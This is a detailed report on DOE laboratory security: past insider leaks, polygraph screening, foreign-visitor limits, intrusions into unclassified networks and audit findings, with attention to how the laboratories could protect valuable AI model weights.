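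In parts of the laboratory, the same person ran a classified computer system and checked its security. Friedman asked how common this was, and replies from about 80 per cent of the laboratory's organisations showed that 62 per cent of these security officers might be supervising their own work. One officer, responsible for a network spread over 22 square miles, rarely visited Quintana's vault and did not know about the scanning project.

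Federal officials could have caught some of this. But NNSA's local office had the equivalent of one and a half employees to review the laboratory's computer systems, and they did not have time to visit the systems. DOE's independent inspectors, who normally came every two years, had not completed an inspection in about four. The 2004 shutdown, which was meant to improve security, was one reason for the delay. An inspection might have found the open ports.

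Better counting of disks would not have stopped Quintana either, because her thumb drive was not on any inventory. An inventory lists only registered copies, so a list of authorised checkpoints would also omit one that somebody had copied without permission.

Los Alamos told the investigators that it had since secured almost all its vulnerable ports, collected its flash drives and ordered staff to lock the racks, but Friedman did not have time to check these claims. In July 2007 the Energy Secretary ordered the new contractor, Los Alamos National Security, to fix long-standing problems with classified information and computer security, according to the Department of Energy's *Compliance Order, Los Alamos National Security, LLC* (2007).

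NNSA also proposed fines of $3 million for the University of California and $300,000 for the new contractor, Government Technology reported. The university had run the laboratory until June 2006 and belonged to the consortium that replaced it. According to SC Media's *Los Alamos breach to cost University of California $2.8 million*, the university first denied liability because Quintana worked for a subcontractor. NNSA (2007) announced that the university accepted responsibility in December and agreed to pay $2.8 million.

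A shortage of money may have been part of the problem. The new contractor said that the laboratory it took over had implemented only a small fraction of NNSA's computer security rules, and that it could not afford to catch up quickly. Three weeks before the police search, the directors of all three weapons laboratories had warned that a planned 30 per cent cut in computer security funding would put their systems at risk.

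### Polygraph tests

Richardson also required key laboratory employees to take polygraph tests, which record breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning. Congress later expanded the programme, which could have covered about 20,000 positions. Scientists at Los Alamos objected strongly, and DOE asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence on polygraphs.

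Their report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), found that the tests could detect lies about a specific incident at rates well above chance but far from perfect. Screening a whole workforce is harder because the questions are vaguer and spies are rare. The report's hypothetical example had 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence supported. Examiners can choose how readily to treat a result as suspicious, so the example covered two settings.

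| Result | Set to catch most spies | Set to avoid false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |

On the first setting, 8 spies and 1,598 other employees would fail, so only about 0.5 per cent of those who failed would be spies. DOE would have to investigate about 200 employees for every spy it found. On the second setting, most spies would pass, and their managers might trust them more as a result.

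The Academies concluded that polygraph tests were not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen employees, and warned that screening could cause agencies to lose skilled staff. They accepted that a polygraph programme might still deter some spies or prompt confessions, even if the test was inaccurate. DOE at first kept the programme. In 2003 it proposed cutting the number of positions covered to about 4,500, and in 2006 it ended routine screening and kept the test mainly for cases where counterintelligence staff had a specific reason to use it.

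Mass polygraph screening at the laboratories was therefore a poor way to find spies. Its effect on recruitment is less certain, because the scientists who objected had several other grievances at the time and no published count shows how many left because of it.

### The Hamre commission and Asian American scientists

Baker and Hamilton had studied only one incident, so Richardson asked John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, to lead a broader commission on science and security at DOE's laboratories. The commission reported in 2002 that the department's policies risked undermining both its security and its science. It thought that managers should be responsible for both, because a separate security office has little reason to care whether research gets done. It also wanted DOE to allocate its security budget by risk and improve its computer security. The open ports at Los Alamos four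 years later suggest that the commission was right about computer security.

The commission criticised the category of "sensitive unclassified" information because scientists could not easily tell what it covered. An employee had similarly complained to Baker and Hamilton that such ambiguity made people complacent. DOE could repeat this mistake by labelling every AI model sensitive. A rule that listed particular models and who could copy them would be easier to follow.

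The Lee case had also made the laboratories less attractive to Asian and Asian American scientists. In 2000, two associations of Asian American academics called for a boycott of jobs there. In July, The New York Times reported that these scientists were avoiding the weapons laboratories and that some complained of harassment and blocked promotions. This is good evidence that the case discouraged applicants for a time, but it does not show how many good scientists the laboratories lost or how long the effect lasted.

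A loss of this kind results from how officials handled the case and does nothing to protect secrets. The Rudman panel, which harshly criticized security at the laboratories, had praised the work of immigrant scientists there and said that some foreign researchers had made contributions "so unique that they are all but irreplaceable", according to AIP.

### Limits on foreign visitors

Congress first restricted visitors in 1999, soon after the Cox Report, when it suspended visits to the weapons laboratories by people from countries on DOE's sensitive list until officials certified that the screening was adequate. It passed a stricter limit in December 2024 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. Since April 2025, citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have needed a government waiver to enter the non-public parts of the weapons laboratories or warhead plants.

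Supporters of tighter limits often cite *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), a report by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company. Strider counted 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and then moved to China between 1987 and 2021 to do research. At least 59 joined the Thousand Talents Program, through which China recruits scientists from abroad, or its branch for younger researchers. Some went on to work on military technology, including hypersonic missiles and warheads that penetrate deep into the ground.

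The report makes a strong case that China has benefited from people trained at Los Alamos, but it does not show that most of them took secrets. Many had been postdoctoral researchers in unclassified fields, and scientists normally apply what they learned in one job to the next. Strider also did not weigh their later work in China against what they contributed at Los Alamos, or count the Chinese scientists who stayed in the United States. The company sells services that help clients detect this kind of recruitment, so it has a financial interest in the subject.

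The law probably makes it harder for China to recruit from the weapons laboratories, since fewer Chinese researchers will work there. It would not have stopped Lee and Quintana from copying classified files, because both had security clearances, which only American citizens can get. The law limits entry to a site, so it does not obviously apply to someone who logs in to a laboratory's unclassified computers from elsewhere.

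The limit does not cover the Office of Science laboratories. They receive far more foreign researchers than the laboratories under the limit, so a similar ban there would do much more damage to science. A ban on foreign visitors would also be broader than necessary to protect model weights at Oak Ridge or Argonne, because DOE could restrict access to only the few projects with a model worth stealing.

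### Which rules were worth their cost

The best rules imposed little burden and addressed a weakness that someone had already exploited. Blocking a USB port barely slows down a scientist whose files are on a network, and it would have stopped Quintana from using a thumb drive. Locking the racks would have cost almost nothing because Los Alamos already owned the locks. Moving disks into central libraries meant that scientists had to go through a librarian to get them, but it left the laboratory with far fewer places to search when one went missing. Nobody has shown that these rules reduced leaks, and it would be hard to do so because leaks are rare and some go undetected.

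The case for mass polygraph screening and for threatening to prosecute honest mistakes is much weaker. Screening would have flagged far more innocent people than spies, and fear of punishment discouraged people from reporting errors. The 2004 shutdown is harder to judge because it also uncovered real safety problems, but it was a response to two missing disks and stopped a great deal of work unrelated to classified media.

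The limits on foreign visitors address a real risk, but how much they improve security or hinder research is unknown. DOE could measure some of the effect on research by tracking how many researchers apply for waivers, how many it refuses, and whether the weapons laboratories take longer to fill unclassified research jobs. It would have to start early, unlike Los Alamos, which stopped work in 2004 but did not begin recording the hours its staff lost until January 2005, when most of them were already back at work.

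## Intrusions into the department's unclassified networks since 2011

Since 2011, hackers have repeatedly broken into DOE's unclassified networks and into outside systems that hold its data. The known thefts mostly involve personnel records and office files. No public report confirms that anyone has remotely stolen files from a laboratory's classified network.

| Date | Target | Way in | Suspect | Known loss | Length of access |
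|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | Oak Ridge | Phishing emails and a browser flaw | None named officially; possibly China | A few megabytes to 1 gigabyte | Up to 8 days |
| July 2013 | DOE personnel database | Outdated web software | A British activist, according to US prosecutors | Records of over 104,000 people | Unclear |
| 2020 | DOE and NNSA | Doctored SolarWinds update | Russian foreign intelligence, according to the US government | None confirmed | Possibly months |
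| August–September 2022 | Argonne, Brookhaven, Livermore | Fake login pages | Cold River, a Russian group | None confirmed | No confirmed entry |
| November 2023 | Idaho's cloud personnel system | Not public | SiegedSec, which claimed responsibility | Records of over 45,000 people | Unclear |
| September 2024 | Three unnamed laboratories | Flaws in Ivanti software | QTFY, a Chinese group, according to the FBI | Not public | Not public |
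| July 2025 | NNSA and other parts of DOE | Flaw in Microsoft SharePoint | Chinese groups, according to Microsoft | None known | Unclear |
| Undated; described in 2026 | Idaho's web servers | Known flaw and default password | APT41, a group with links to China | Not public | About 36 hours |

### Attacks through staff email

On 7 April 2011 employees at Oak Ridge began to receive emails that appeared to come from the benefits department. Popular Science (2011) reported that the hackers sent 530 of them and that 57 people clicked on a link in them, which infected two computers. Threatpost gives 573 recipients. The link exploited a zero-day flaw in Internet Explorer, one that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Barbara Penland, the laboratory's spokeswoman, told Route Fifty (2011) that one computer "was set up in a way that gave access to our network".

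The malware looked for technical information and tried to send it out. Administrators noticed a problem with a server on 11 April, and on 15 April they cut off the laboratory's email and internet access. Email returned on 19 April, but the laboratory still had no internet access ten days after the cut-off, according to eWeek. Disconnecting was probably the right decision, since it stopped the leak, but it disrupted work at a laboratory with about 5,000 staff.

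Oak Ridge first said it had lost only a few megabytes of data and did not know who was responsible. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Oak Ridge National Laboratory*, an entry in a list of state-sponsored attacks, puts the loss at about a gigabyte and names China as the suspected sponsor, but gives no source for either claim. The larger figure may come from a fuller investigation, but it is too uncertain to replace the first.

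Reports also differ on Jaguar, the laboratory's supercomputer at the time. Threatpost wrote that the attack seemed not to have affected it, and that officials thought the hackers were after business systems. Federal News Network's *How to bounce back from a cyber attack* (2011) reported that the laboratory had shut Jaguar down. Both could be true if Oak Ridge did so as a precaution, and neither report suggests that the hackers reached it.

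The hacking group Cold River tried to steal passwords from three of the department's laboratories in 2022. Reuters reported in January 2023 that the group had emailed nuclear scientists at Argonne, Brookhaven and Livermore and built a fake login page for each laboratory. Reuters could not establish whether any scientist had entered a password. In December 2023 the British and American governments linked Cold River to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

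*New warnings that Russian operatives are targeting the emails of US nuclear* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a Russian campaign that uses a newer technique, in which malware runs as soon as someone opens an email on a vulnerable system, even if they click on nothing in it. The malware can copy three months of messages and the organisation's whole email directory. Proofpoint, an email security company, said the hackers were targeting people with an interest in nuclear fusion, presumably to see how far other countries had got. DOE did not answer Lyngaas's questions, and his article does not identify any laboratory as a victim.

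### Personnel records and suppliers

In July 2013 hackers copied a DOE personnel database through an application that staff could reach from the internet. The application ran outdated software with known flaws. The stolen records included names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. US prosecutors accused Lauri Love, a British activist, of hacking DOE and several other agencies in 2012 and 2013. An English court blocked his extradition in 2018, and he was never tried in the United States.

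In 2023, a group of activist hackers called SiegedSec stole Idaho National Laboratory personnel records from an outside vendor's cloud system, without going through the laboratory's own network, and published them. The records covered current and former employees and some of their relatives, and included bank details. The group probably had no interest in reactor research, since it offered to take the data down if the laboratory would work on creating real-life catgirls. But once the records were public, a foreign intelligence service could use them too, for example to choose whom to approach or to write a convincing phishing email.

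Hackers can also get into the department's own machines through its suppliers. In 2020 hackers added malicious code to an update for Orion, a network-monitoring program from the company SolarWinds, and thousands of customers installed it. Monitoring software is a useful place to hide malicious code because it connects to many other machines and may hold administrators' passwords. Quartz's *A Microsoft software flaw gave hackers access to the U.S. nuclear weapons* lists DOE and NNSA among the organisations affected. DOE said in December 2020, within days of the discovery, that the malware had reached only its business networks. In April 2021 the US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

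### Flaws in internet-facing software

FedTech's *How Idaho National Laboratory Turned a Cyberattack Into a Zero-Trust Roadmap* (2026) describes a separate breach, which Robert Roser, the laboratory's head of cybersecurity, discussed at a conference in 2026. Roser said APT41 got into the laboratory's internet-facing servers, where a developer had installed an application that used an open-source component with a known flaw and had left the default password in place.

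His team noticed the intruders within 24 hours and took all the servers offline after about 36 hours. The team had no complete list of the applications on them. The security software had raised an alarm but could not act on it, because someone had largely disabled its automatic responses after staff complained that it slowed their work. Supercomputer users, who care about speed, might well make the same complaint.

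FedTech does not report when the breach happened or whether APT41 took anything. The magazine belongs to a technology reseller, and Roser was speaking at an event run by Zscaler, whose products his laboratory bought afterwards. These ties are a reason to be cautious about his praise for the remedy, but he had little reason to exaggerate his own laboratory's mistakes.

The Justice Department (2026) announced on 26 August that it had seized internet domains belonging to QTFY, a hacking group. It said a company in Nanjing employed the group, whose victims included DOE. QTFY broke into the networks of three national laboratories in September 2024, according to an FBI affidavit described in CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*. The hackers combined several zero-day flaws in Ivanti's Cloud Services Appliance, a device that connects an organisation's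 network to computers outside it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that QTFY typically then stole genuine login details so that it could stay in a network.

The group may not have singled out the laboratories. Its scanning system had more than 200 ready-made attacks and handled over two million tasks on one day in 2024, according to the FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure with Malicious Distributed* (2026). But the group had also scanned DOE in May 2018 and failed to get in. The group's company had clients including China's civilian intelligence agency and its military, according to The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*, so even if a break-in began with an opportunistic scan, a spy agency could still have chosen what to copy. A Chinese embassy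 spokesperson said that China opposes all cyberattacks and accused the United States of using the subject to smear it.

Officials have not named the three laboratories or disclosed what, if anything, the hackers took. The joint advisory mentions stolen data in its account of QTFY's attacks on more than 300 organisations in May 2024, but not in its account of the laboratories. QTFY may have taken nothing from the laboratories, or the government may prefer not to publish the losses.

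The SharePoint attack of July 2025 exploited another zero-day flaw. SharePoint is Microsoft's system for storing and sharing office documents, and the flaw affected only organisations that ran it on their own servers. DOE said the attack had a minimal effect because the department mostly uses Microsoft's cloud version. Salem (2025) reports in *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* that Microsoft identified three Chinese groups exploiting the flaw, with the earliest attacks on 7 July. This does not establish which of them entered NNSA's servers, or when. DOE dated the attack to 18 July, so the hackers could have had access for less than a week, but Quartz notes that they may have kept it by stealing login details.

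### Why the public evidence is incomplete

In every confirmed case with a known target, the hackers got into office systems, web servers or a supplier. This fits what is known about the air gaps around the classified networks, but it is weaker evidence that information has never leaked from those networks.

The government has good reasons to hide a breach of a classified network. Announcing it would alert the intruders that they had been noticed and might show other countries where to look. In 2008, malware on a flash drive spread to classified military computers, and the Pentagon did not officially confirm the breach until 2010. A similar incident at a weapons laboratory could remain secret for at least as long.

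Even breaches of unclassified networks can take years to become public. The public learned about the three laboratories 23 months after QTFY broke in, and only because the FBI wanted a court's permission to seize the group's domains. *Threat Actors Chained Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Cloud Service Applications*, an earlier advisory from the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had explained the technique without naming the victims. Other intrusions have probably gone undisclosed or undetected.

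Statements made early in an investigation are also unreliable, usually because investigators have not finished counting. In August 2013 DOE told employees that the theft of personnel records affected about 14,000 people. It raised the figure to 53,000 later that month, and its inspector general eventually counted more than 104,000.

The 2025 reassurance that no sensitive or classified NNSA information was "known to have been compromised" is similarly weak. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) attributes it to one unnamed person and appeared five days after the date DOE gave for the start of the attack. The claim may well be correct, but investigators could not have learned much in that time about intruders who had used stolen passwords to look like ordinary staff.

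Officials also choose their words carefully. In November 2026 hackers breached an unclassified system that the CIA and other intelligence agencies use. An official said there had been no "disruptions" to classified systems, according to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026). A spy can copy a file without disrupting a system, so the statement alone would not rule out theft. However, a separate, anonymous source told the Associated Press that the breach involved no classified information. Reports have not named DOE as a victim.

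Early accounts can also be exaggerated. The Justice Department counts the Senate among QTFY's victims, and The Indian Express named it in a headline about break-ins, but the joint advisory records only a failed attempt there. The evidence about the three laboratories is stronger because the affidavit describes intrusions into their networks.

### From an office computer to a supercomputer

Oak Ridge also had to distinguish its office network from its supercomputer in 2007, when hackers may have copied a database of everyone who had visited the laboratory between 1990 and 2004. Some people assumed that the hackers had also reached the supercomputer, but a spokesman told CBS News that there had been "no access at all" to it.

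Oak Ridge's office computers and its Frontier supercomputer have separate logins and storage. Someone who controls an office computer can read its user's email and documents, but cannot log in to Frontier with a stolen password alone, because Frontier also requires a code from a security token.

However, malware on a scientist's computer can wait until the scientist logs in to the supercomputer, then send its own commands through the open connection, where they appear to come from the scientist. The intruder can then read whatever the scientist can, or every project's files if the computer belongs to an administrator. If a team member has already copied a checkpoint to an office server or a laptop, the intruder can steal that copy without accessing the supercomputer.

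In May 2020 several European computing centres, including the one that ran Britain's ARCHER, shut down their supercomputers after intruders logged in with stolen user credentials. Some of the intruders apparently wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but the same access would have let them copy research files.

None of the known DOE breaches tested how well the laboratories protect valuable model weights. The laboratories had few or no models worth stealing before 2025, and they keep their copy of OpenAI's o3 on a classified network. The lack of any reported theft of weights is therefore weak evidence that they could protect a frontier model trained on the Frontier or Aurora supercomputers.

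The breaches give some idea of how much time a thief might have. Idaho's team responded quickly, but 36 hours is far longer than the 11 minutes a thief would need to copy the 800-gigabyte model in the earlier example over a fast connection. If the laboratory limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, he would have about 16 gigabytes after 36 hours, or 2 per cent of the file. Under the same limit, he would have had only about a tenth of it at Oak Ridge in 2011, where up to eight days passed before the cut-off.

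A laboratory that trains a valuable model on unclassified machines should therefore protect the weights on the assumption that a foreign intelligence service will at some point have access to its office network. Administrators could manage the model's storage from computers they never use for email or browsing. The laboratory could also forbid copies of the weights on office systems and require a second person to approve any large transfer. Security software on the storage system would need to block suspicious transfers automatically, even if this sometimes interrupts scientists' legitimate work.

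## What government auditors found

GAO, which works for Congress, and DOE's own Inspector General both audit how well the department protects its information. Since 2022 they have reported outdated software, loose control of administrators' accounts and an insider-threat programme that was incomplete after eight years. They have also credited DOE with fixing many problems. Most of their findings concern weaknesses that someone could exploit rather than known thefts.

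### How the auditors work

GAO's reviews often begin with a request from Congress. GAO staff read an agency's documents, interview officials and contractors, and compare what they learn with federal requirements. GAO then publishes the status of each recommendation until it considers the recommendation closed.

Federal law requires DOE's Office of Inspector General, an independent office inside the department, to evaluate the department's unclassified cybersecurity every year. Its auditors scan servers and workstations for known flaws, try some methods of attack and check whether sites have fixed earlier problems. The accounting firm KPMG does part of the work.

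Neither the Government Accountability Office (GAO) nor DOE's inspector general (IG) can order the department to change anything. But the department has to tell Congress each year, in its *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting*, which of their recommendations are still open, and this puts some pressure on managers who are slow to act on them.

The Inspector General's office chooses which systems to examine by judgement, not at random, and *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2025) warns that the weaknesses at some sites may not be typical of the department. The office also withholds the names of the sites, so outsiders cannot tell whether it tested the computing centres at Oak Ridge or Argonne. Findings may rise from one year to the next simply because the auditors looked in different places.

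### Cyber risk management at NNSA

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) examined whether NNSA and the seven contractors that ran its sites followed six basic practices: assigning responsibility for cyber risk, having a strategy for it, documenting policies, assessing risks across the organisation, identifying security controls that several systems can share, and monitoring risks continuously. The results differed between three kinds of computer system.

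| Systems | NNSA | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional IT, including computers for weapons design | Four practices fully in place, two partly | Three fully in place |
| Operational technology, such as factory equipment and building controls | None fully in place | Awaiting specific guidance from NNSA |
| IT inside weapons or in contact with them | Most in place or under way, but no risk strategy | Awaiting specific guidance from NNSA |

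NNSA and its contractors had monitoring strategies for traditional IT that lacked important elements. GAO thought this would make it harder for them to respond to new threats. But these are tests of management, so a contractor with an incomplete strategy may still have well-protected computers.

NNSA agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since closed every one as implemented.

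| Recommendation | Main evidence for closing it |
|---|---|
| 1. Update NNSA's cybersecurity directive | New directive, September 2024 |
| 2. Complete the monitoring strategies | New programme plan, May 2024, and the directive |
| 3. Assign all risk management roles | The same plan and directive |
| 4. Maintain a risk strategy at every site | The same plan and directive |
| 5. Identify the resources that operational technology needs | Business case, February 2024 |
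| 6. Write a risk strategy for weapons IT | Strategy, September 2023 |
| 7. Remind contractors to monitor subcontractors | Guidance, December 2022, and the directive |
| 8. Evaluate contractors on that monitoring every year | Guidance, December 2022 |
| 9. Require independent checks of contractors' and subcontractors' security | The directive |

Most of this evidence is paperwork. For example, GAO closed the second recommendation because NNSA had directed its contractors to develop proper monitoring strategies. In explaining the closure, GAO did not mention any test of whether the contractors now monitor their networks better. The closures are therefore weaker evidence of safer computers at NNSA than of clearer rules, for which they are good evidence.

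### Who checks the subcontractors

Recommendations 7 to 9 dealt with oversight of subcontractors' security. Because contractors run the weapons laboratories, NNSA has no contract with a company that a laboratory hires, for example, to maintain a storage system. It relies on the laboratory's operator to check that company's security. NNSA's directive already required such checks in 2022, but three of the seven contractors told GAO that they did not consider them a contractual duty, and the others varied in how well they did them.

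If the operator does not check whether its subcontractors protect sensitive information, probably nobody does. An NNSA official had proposed including these checks in the contractors' yearly evaluations, but NNSA could not give GAO any evidence that it had done so. As a result, NNSA had little assurance that subcontractors were protecting its information. The University of California relied on the same gap in oversight in 2007, when it first denied liability for the files that Jessica Quintana, a subcontractor's employee, had taken home from Los Alamos.

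The three contractors may have been right, because federal rules generally bind a contractor only through its contract. In May 2026 KPMG reported that DOE had outdated contracts, policies or requirements in this area, including those on standard terms for contractors and subcontractors, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026). KPMG also found that DOE had no complete inventory of its information systems. DOE accepted all 11 of KPMG's recommendations.

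NNSA's new directive should settle the question for the weapons laboratories, but it does not apply to Oak Ridge or Argonne, which the Office of Science oversees. If a vendor's employee with administrator privileges at Oak Ridge copied an outside team's model, the laboratory, the vendor and DOE could each argue that another party was responsible for monitoring that employee.

Responsibility is also unclear among federal officials. Some sites follow the cybersecurity instructions of their local federal office but not those of DOE's chief information officer, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025). Some have resisted the chief information officer's efforts as "unfunded mandates". The Rudman panel described similar confusion in 1999. At one site the Inspector General tested in 2024, two organisations each thought fixing known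 flaws was not their job, and workstations went without updates.

The sites reasonably complain that new rules without funding force them to take staff from other security work, and local managers may know their own systems better. But a hacker who gets into one laboratory may try the same method at the next, and DOE has no central organisation that collects and compares cyber data from all its sites as events happen.

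### The insider-threat programme

DOE set up its Insider Threat Program in 2014 to deal with employees, contractors and trusted visitors who might misuse their access. It is the program most likely to catch a scientist who copies a model's weights, because he may already have permission to read the file.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) compared DOE's insider threat programme with the minimum federal standards, using four earlier independent assessments and interviews with officials and contractors. More than eight years after the programme began, DOE had not implemented seven required measures. Independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations, but the department did not formally track its responses. It also did not ensure that employees were trained to recognise and report possible insider threats.

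GAO attributed the delay partly to divided leadership. The programme's senior official worked in the security office, but the counterintelligence office, which reported separately to the Secretary, controlled incident analysis and response. A supervisor's report of odd behaviour could therefore go to one office while the other had the authority to act on it. Funding was also a problem, because DOE's budget had no dedicated money for the contractor-run weapons sites to do their part.

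DOE agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations. GAO has closed five of them, four because of an order that DOE revised in December 2024:

- The programme's senior official now oversees a single centre that analyses reports.
- The order sets out one approach for the whole department and gives local working groups 14 detailed duties, where the old order had four vague ones.
- Contractors have clearer written duties.
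- Each part of the department must identify the resources it contributes.

DOE satisfied the fifth by resuming the programme's annual reports.

The other two recommendations are partly complete. One was to track the response to independent reviews. DOE planned to have a tracking system by 30 June 2023, according to Exchange Monitor's *Energy Department efforts to root out insider threats still piecemeal*, but in May 2026 GAO was still waiting to see a full system in operation. The other was to work out how much money, staff and technology the programme needs and recommend where they should go. DOE has decided who will make those recommendations, and GAO is watching for them and for any extra resources. The second gap is probably more serious, because the sites need staff to carry out the 14 duties.

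### Foreign visitors and outside ties

Worries about foreign visitors to the weapons laboratories predate the Cox Report. By 1997 secret weapons research had declined and unclassified work with other countries was growing, which brought in more foreign scientists. GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997) examined background checks on these visitors, controls on sensitive information and limits on where visitors could go. In *Department of Energy* (1998), GAO told Congress that the problems persisted. This public warning came several months before the W-88 case became news.

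New rules have replaced the ones that GAO examined. The Department of Energy issued its current order on foreign visitors on 31 March 2026. The order serves as the policy that Congress required in December 2024 for assessing the counterintelligence risk of visitors to the national laboratories. Staff must apply any legal ban on entry, such as the one on citizens of certain countries at the weapons sites, before they consider a request on its merits.

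Chinese citizens still made about 1,900 short-term visits to the laboratories in fiscal year 2025, according to DOE figures in a letter from a group of senators to the Energy Secretary (Office of Senator Lee, 2026). The senators argued that such access exposes American research to foreign intelligence services. The number of visits does not measure that risk, because it does not distinguish a seminar speaker from someone with a supercomputer account.

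Since 2020, DOE has banned its employees and those of the laboratories from joining talent programmes sponsored by the governments of countries it considers a risk. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025) found uneven compliance with the order that contains this ban. Another Inspector General audit, *Additional Actions Could Improve the Department of Energy's Pilot Vetting Process* (2026), covered the office that vets funding recipients for research-security risks. DOE accepted both of the audit's recommendations, which called for formal procedures and more consistent reviews.

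### Unclassified computers in fiscal year 2024

For fiscal year 2024, the DOE Office of Inspector General tested systems at 29 DOE locations, including some of NNSA's. It found that the department had carried out 19 of 63 earlier recommendations, or 30 per cent. It made 79 new ones, and the department quickly dealt with three of them, leaving 120 recommendations open at the end of the year. Managers accepted 75 of the 79 new recommendations. The office kept the other four open because it thought its test results supported them.

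The share that DOE closes has varied a good deal.

| Fiscal year | Earlier recommendations | Closed | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35 | 27 | 77% |
| 2022 | 61 | 23 | 38% |
| 2023 | 73 | 45 | 62% |
| 2024 | 63 | 19 | 30% |

The 2024 figure is low partly because three sites had not finished their repairs and asked the auditors not to retest them. New recommendations rose from 39 in 2023 to 79 in 2024, but this does not necessarily mean that the laboratories' security got worse. Judging by the list of open recommendations in the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), at least 45 of the 79 seem to have come from two specialised reviews, one of a regional power agency's transmission systems and one of the system that tracks security clearances.

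Some sites had poor results. At one, 58 of 62 workstations had software that its makers no longer supported, with more than 120 serious flaws between them. At another, the auditors found over 510 flaws from missing updates on 10 of 15 servers in 2023. When they returned, they found 660 on 17 of 18 servers.

At six of the 29 locations, KPMG also rated 37 aspects of security on a scale from 1 (improvised) to 5 (optimised). The White House budget office treats a 4 as the minimum for effective security. Only 52 of the 222 ratings were 4 or higher. The table gives the ratings most relevant to protecting a large, valuable file.

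| Control | Ratings at the six sites | Effective sites |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login for administrators | 4, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5 |
| Phishing-resistant login for other users | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | 2, 4, 4, 2, 3, 2 | 2 |
| Encrypting sensitive data and limiting removable media | 1, 4, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| Detecting and analysing incidents | 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
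| Restricting and reviewing administrators' accounts | 2, 2, 3, 1, 3, 3 | 0 |
| Preventing the removal of data from the network | 1, 2, 3, 1, 3, 3 | 0 |

Most of these sites were fairly good at stopping outsiders from logging in. They were much weaker at detecting or stopping someone already inside, and none was effective at preventing that person from taking data out. These weaknesses would help someone trying to steal a model. The ratings cover whole sites, though, and a supercomputing centre may be better protected than the offices around it.

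Weak records can also make a theft harder to investigate. One site had not separated the job of managing access from the job of managing logs, so an administrator could in principle give himself access to a file and then delete the evidence. Friedman had found a similar overlap at Los Alamos after the Quintana case.

### Repeat findings and lost staff in 2025

The DOE Office of Inspector General published less detail for fiscal year 2025 and did not disclose how many sites it tested. Its *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) reports 33 findings, 13 of which repeated findings from earlier years. Thirty of the findings came with a total of 73 recommendations, nine of which were disputed by managers at two locations. The total of 73 cannot be compared with the previous year's 120 because it excludes recommendations that the office tracks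 in other reports.

The share of earlier recommendations that DOE closed is also unclear. The DOE Office of Inspector General told Congress that the department had closed 15, but the office's own breakdown by programme adds up to 32. The two figures may cover different sets of recommendations.

Of the Office of Science's 24 open recommendations, 11 were repeats, compared with three of NNSA's 22. The Office of Science may be slower to fix known problems, or the auditors may have returned to more of its sites. Two recommendations from an August 2023 report on unclassified cybersecurity at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, were still open in March 2026.

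DOE has fewer people to deal with these problems. During 2025 it lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees through resignation programmes, retirements and other personnel actions, according to the Inspector General's December 2025 report on management challenges. A hiring freeze from January to October made it harder to replace them. The department told the Inspector General's office that it was prioritising critical jobs and offering recruitment incentives.

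The figure covers only federal employees, not the contractor staff who run most of the laboratories' computers day to day. The cuts would affect security mainly through supervision, but the size of that effect is uncertain because the published total does not show how many of those who left worked on security or contracts. Supervision was already thin in places long before the cuts, as the Quintana case showed at Los Alamos.

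### Compliance gaps and exploited weaknesses

An audit finding usually means that a site has not met a requirement, and does not mean that anyone has broken in. The auditors tested whether an attacker could use some of the flaws they found in 2024, but did not establish whether anyone had used them all.

Some gaps have little to do with theft. The auditors criticised several sites for leaving the cost of rebuilding a system after a ransomware attack out of their risk assessments. At four sites, 82 of 101 systems still followed an edition of the government's catalogue of security controls that officials had withdrawn in September 2021. The old and new editions have much in common, so a system that follows the old one may be reasonably secure.

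Other gaps are much more like those used in real attacks. At one site, the auditors found nine office machines and a remote-access device that still had their factory login settings, and file shares that let anyone open folders of sensitive information. Hackers got into Idaho National Laboratory's web servers with the help of a default password.

The auditors also reported some positive findings. In one 2024 review, six sites had configured their firewalls to limit access, scanned routinely for flaws and set up processes for installing updates. Five of six had tested their staff with fake phishing emails. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2026) concluded that DOE had met a 2015 law's requirements for sharing information about cyber threats, and made no recommendations. DOE's long-standing entry on GAO's high-risk list has also narrowed. Since 2013 it has covered only contracts and projects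 worth at least $750 million at NNSA and the office that cleans up old nuclear sites, so it no longer includes the Office of Science.

The repeat findings are harder to excuse than the number of findings. Once auditors report a flaw, the site knows exactly what is wrong, and a year is long enough to install missing updates. DOE's defenders could fairly say of the total that auditors look for faults, and that any organisation with so many sites would have a long list.

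### Audits of AI models

None of the reports that the DOE Office of Inspector General issued between October 2025 and March 2026 mentions AI models, their weights or the Genesis Mission in its title. Most concern contractors' costs, financial statements and grants. The office had earlier audited the use of AI in DOE's intelligence work and concluded that the department needed to make more progress.

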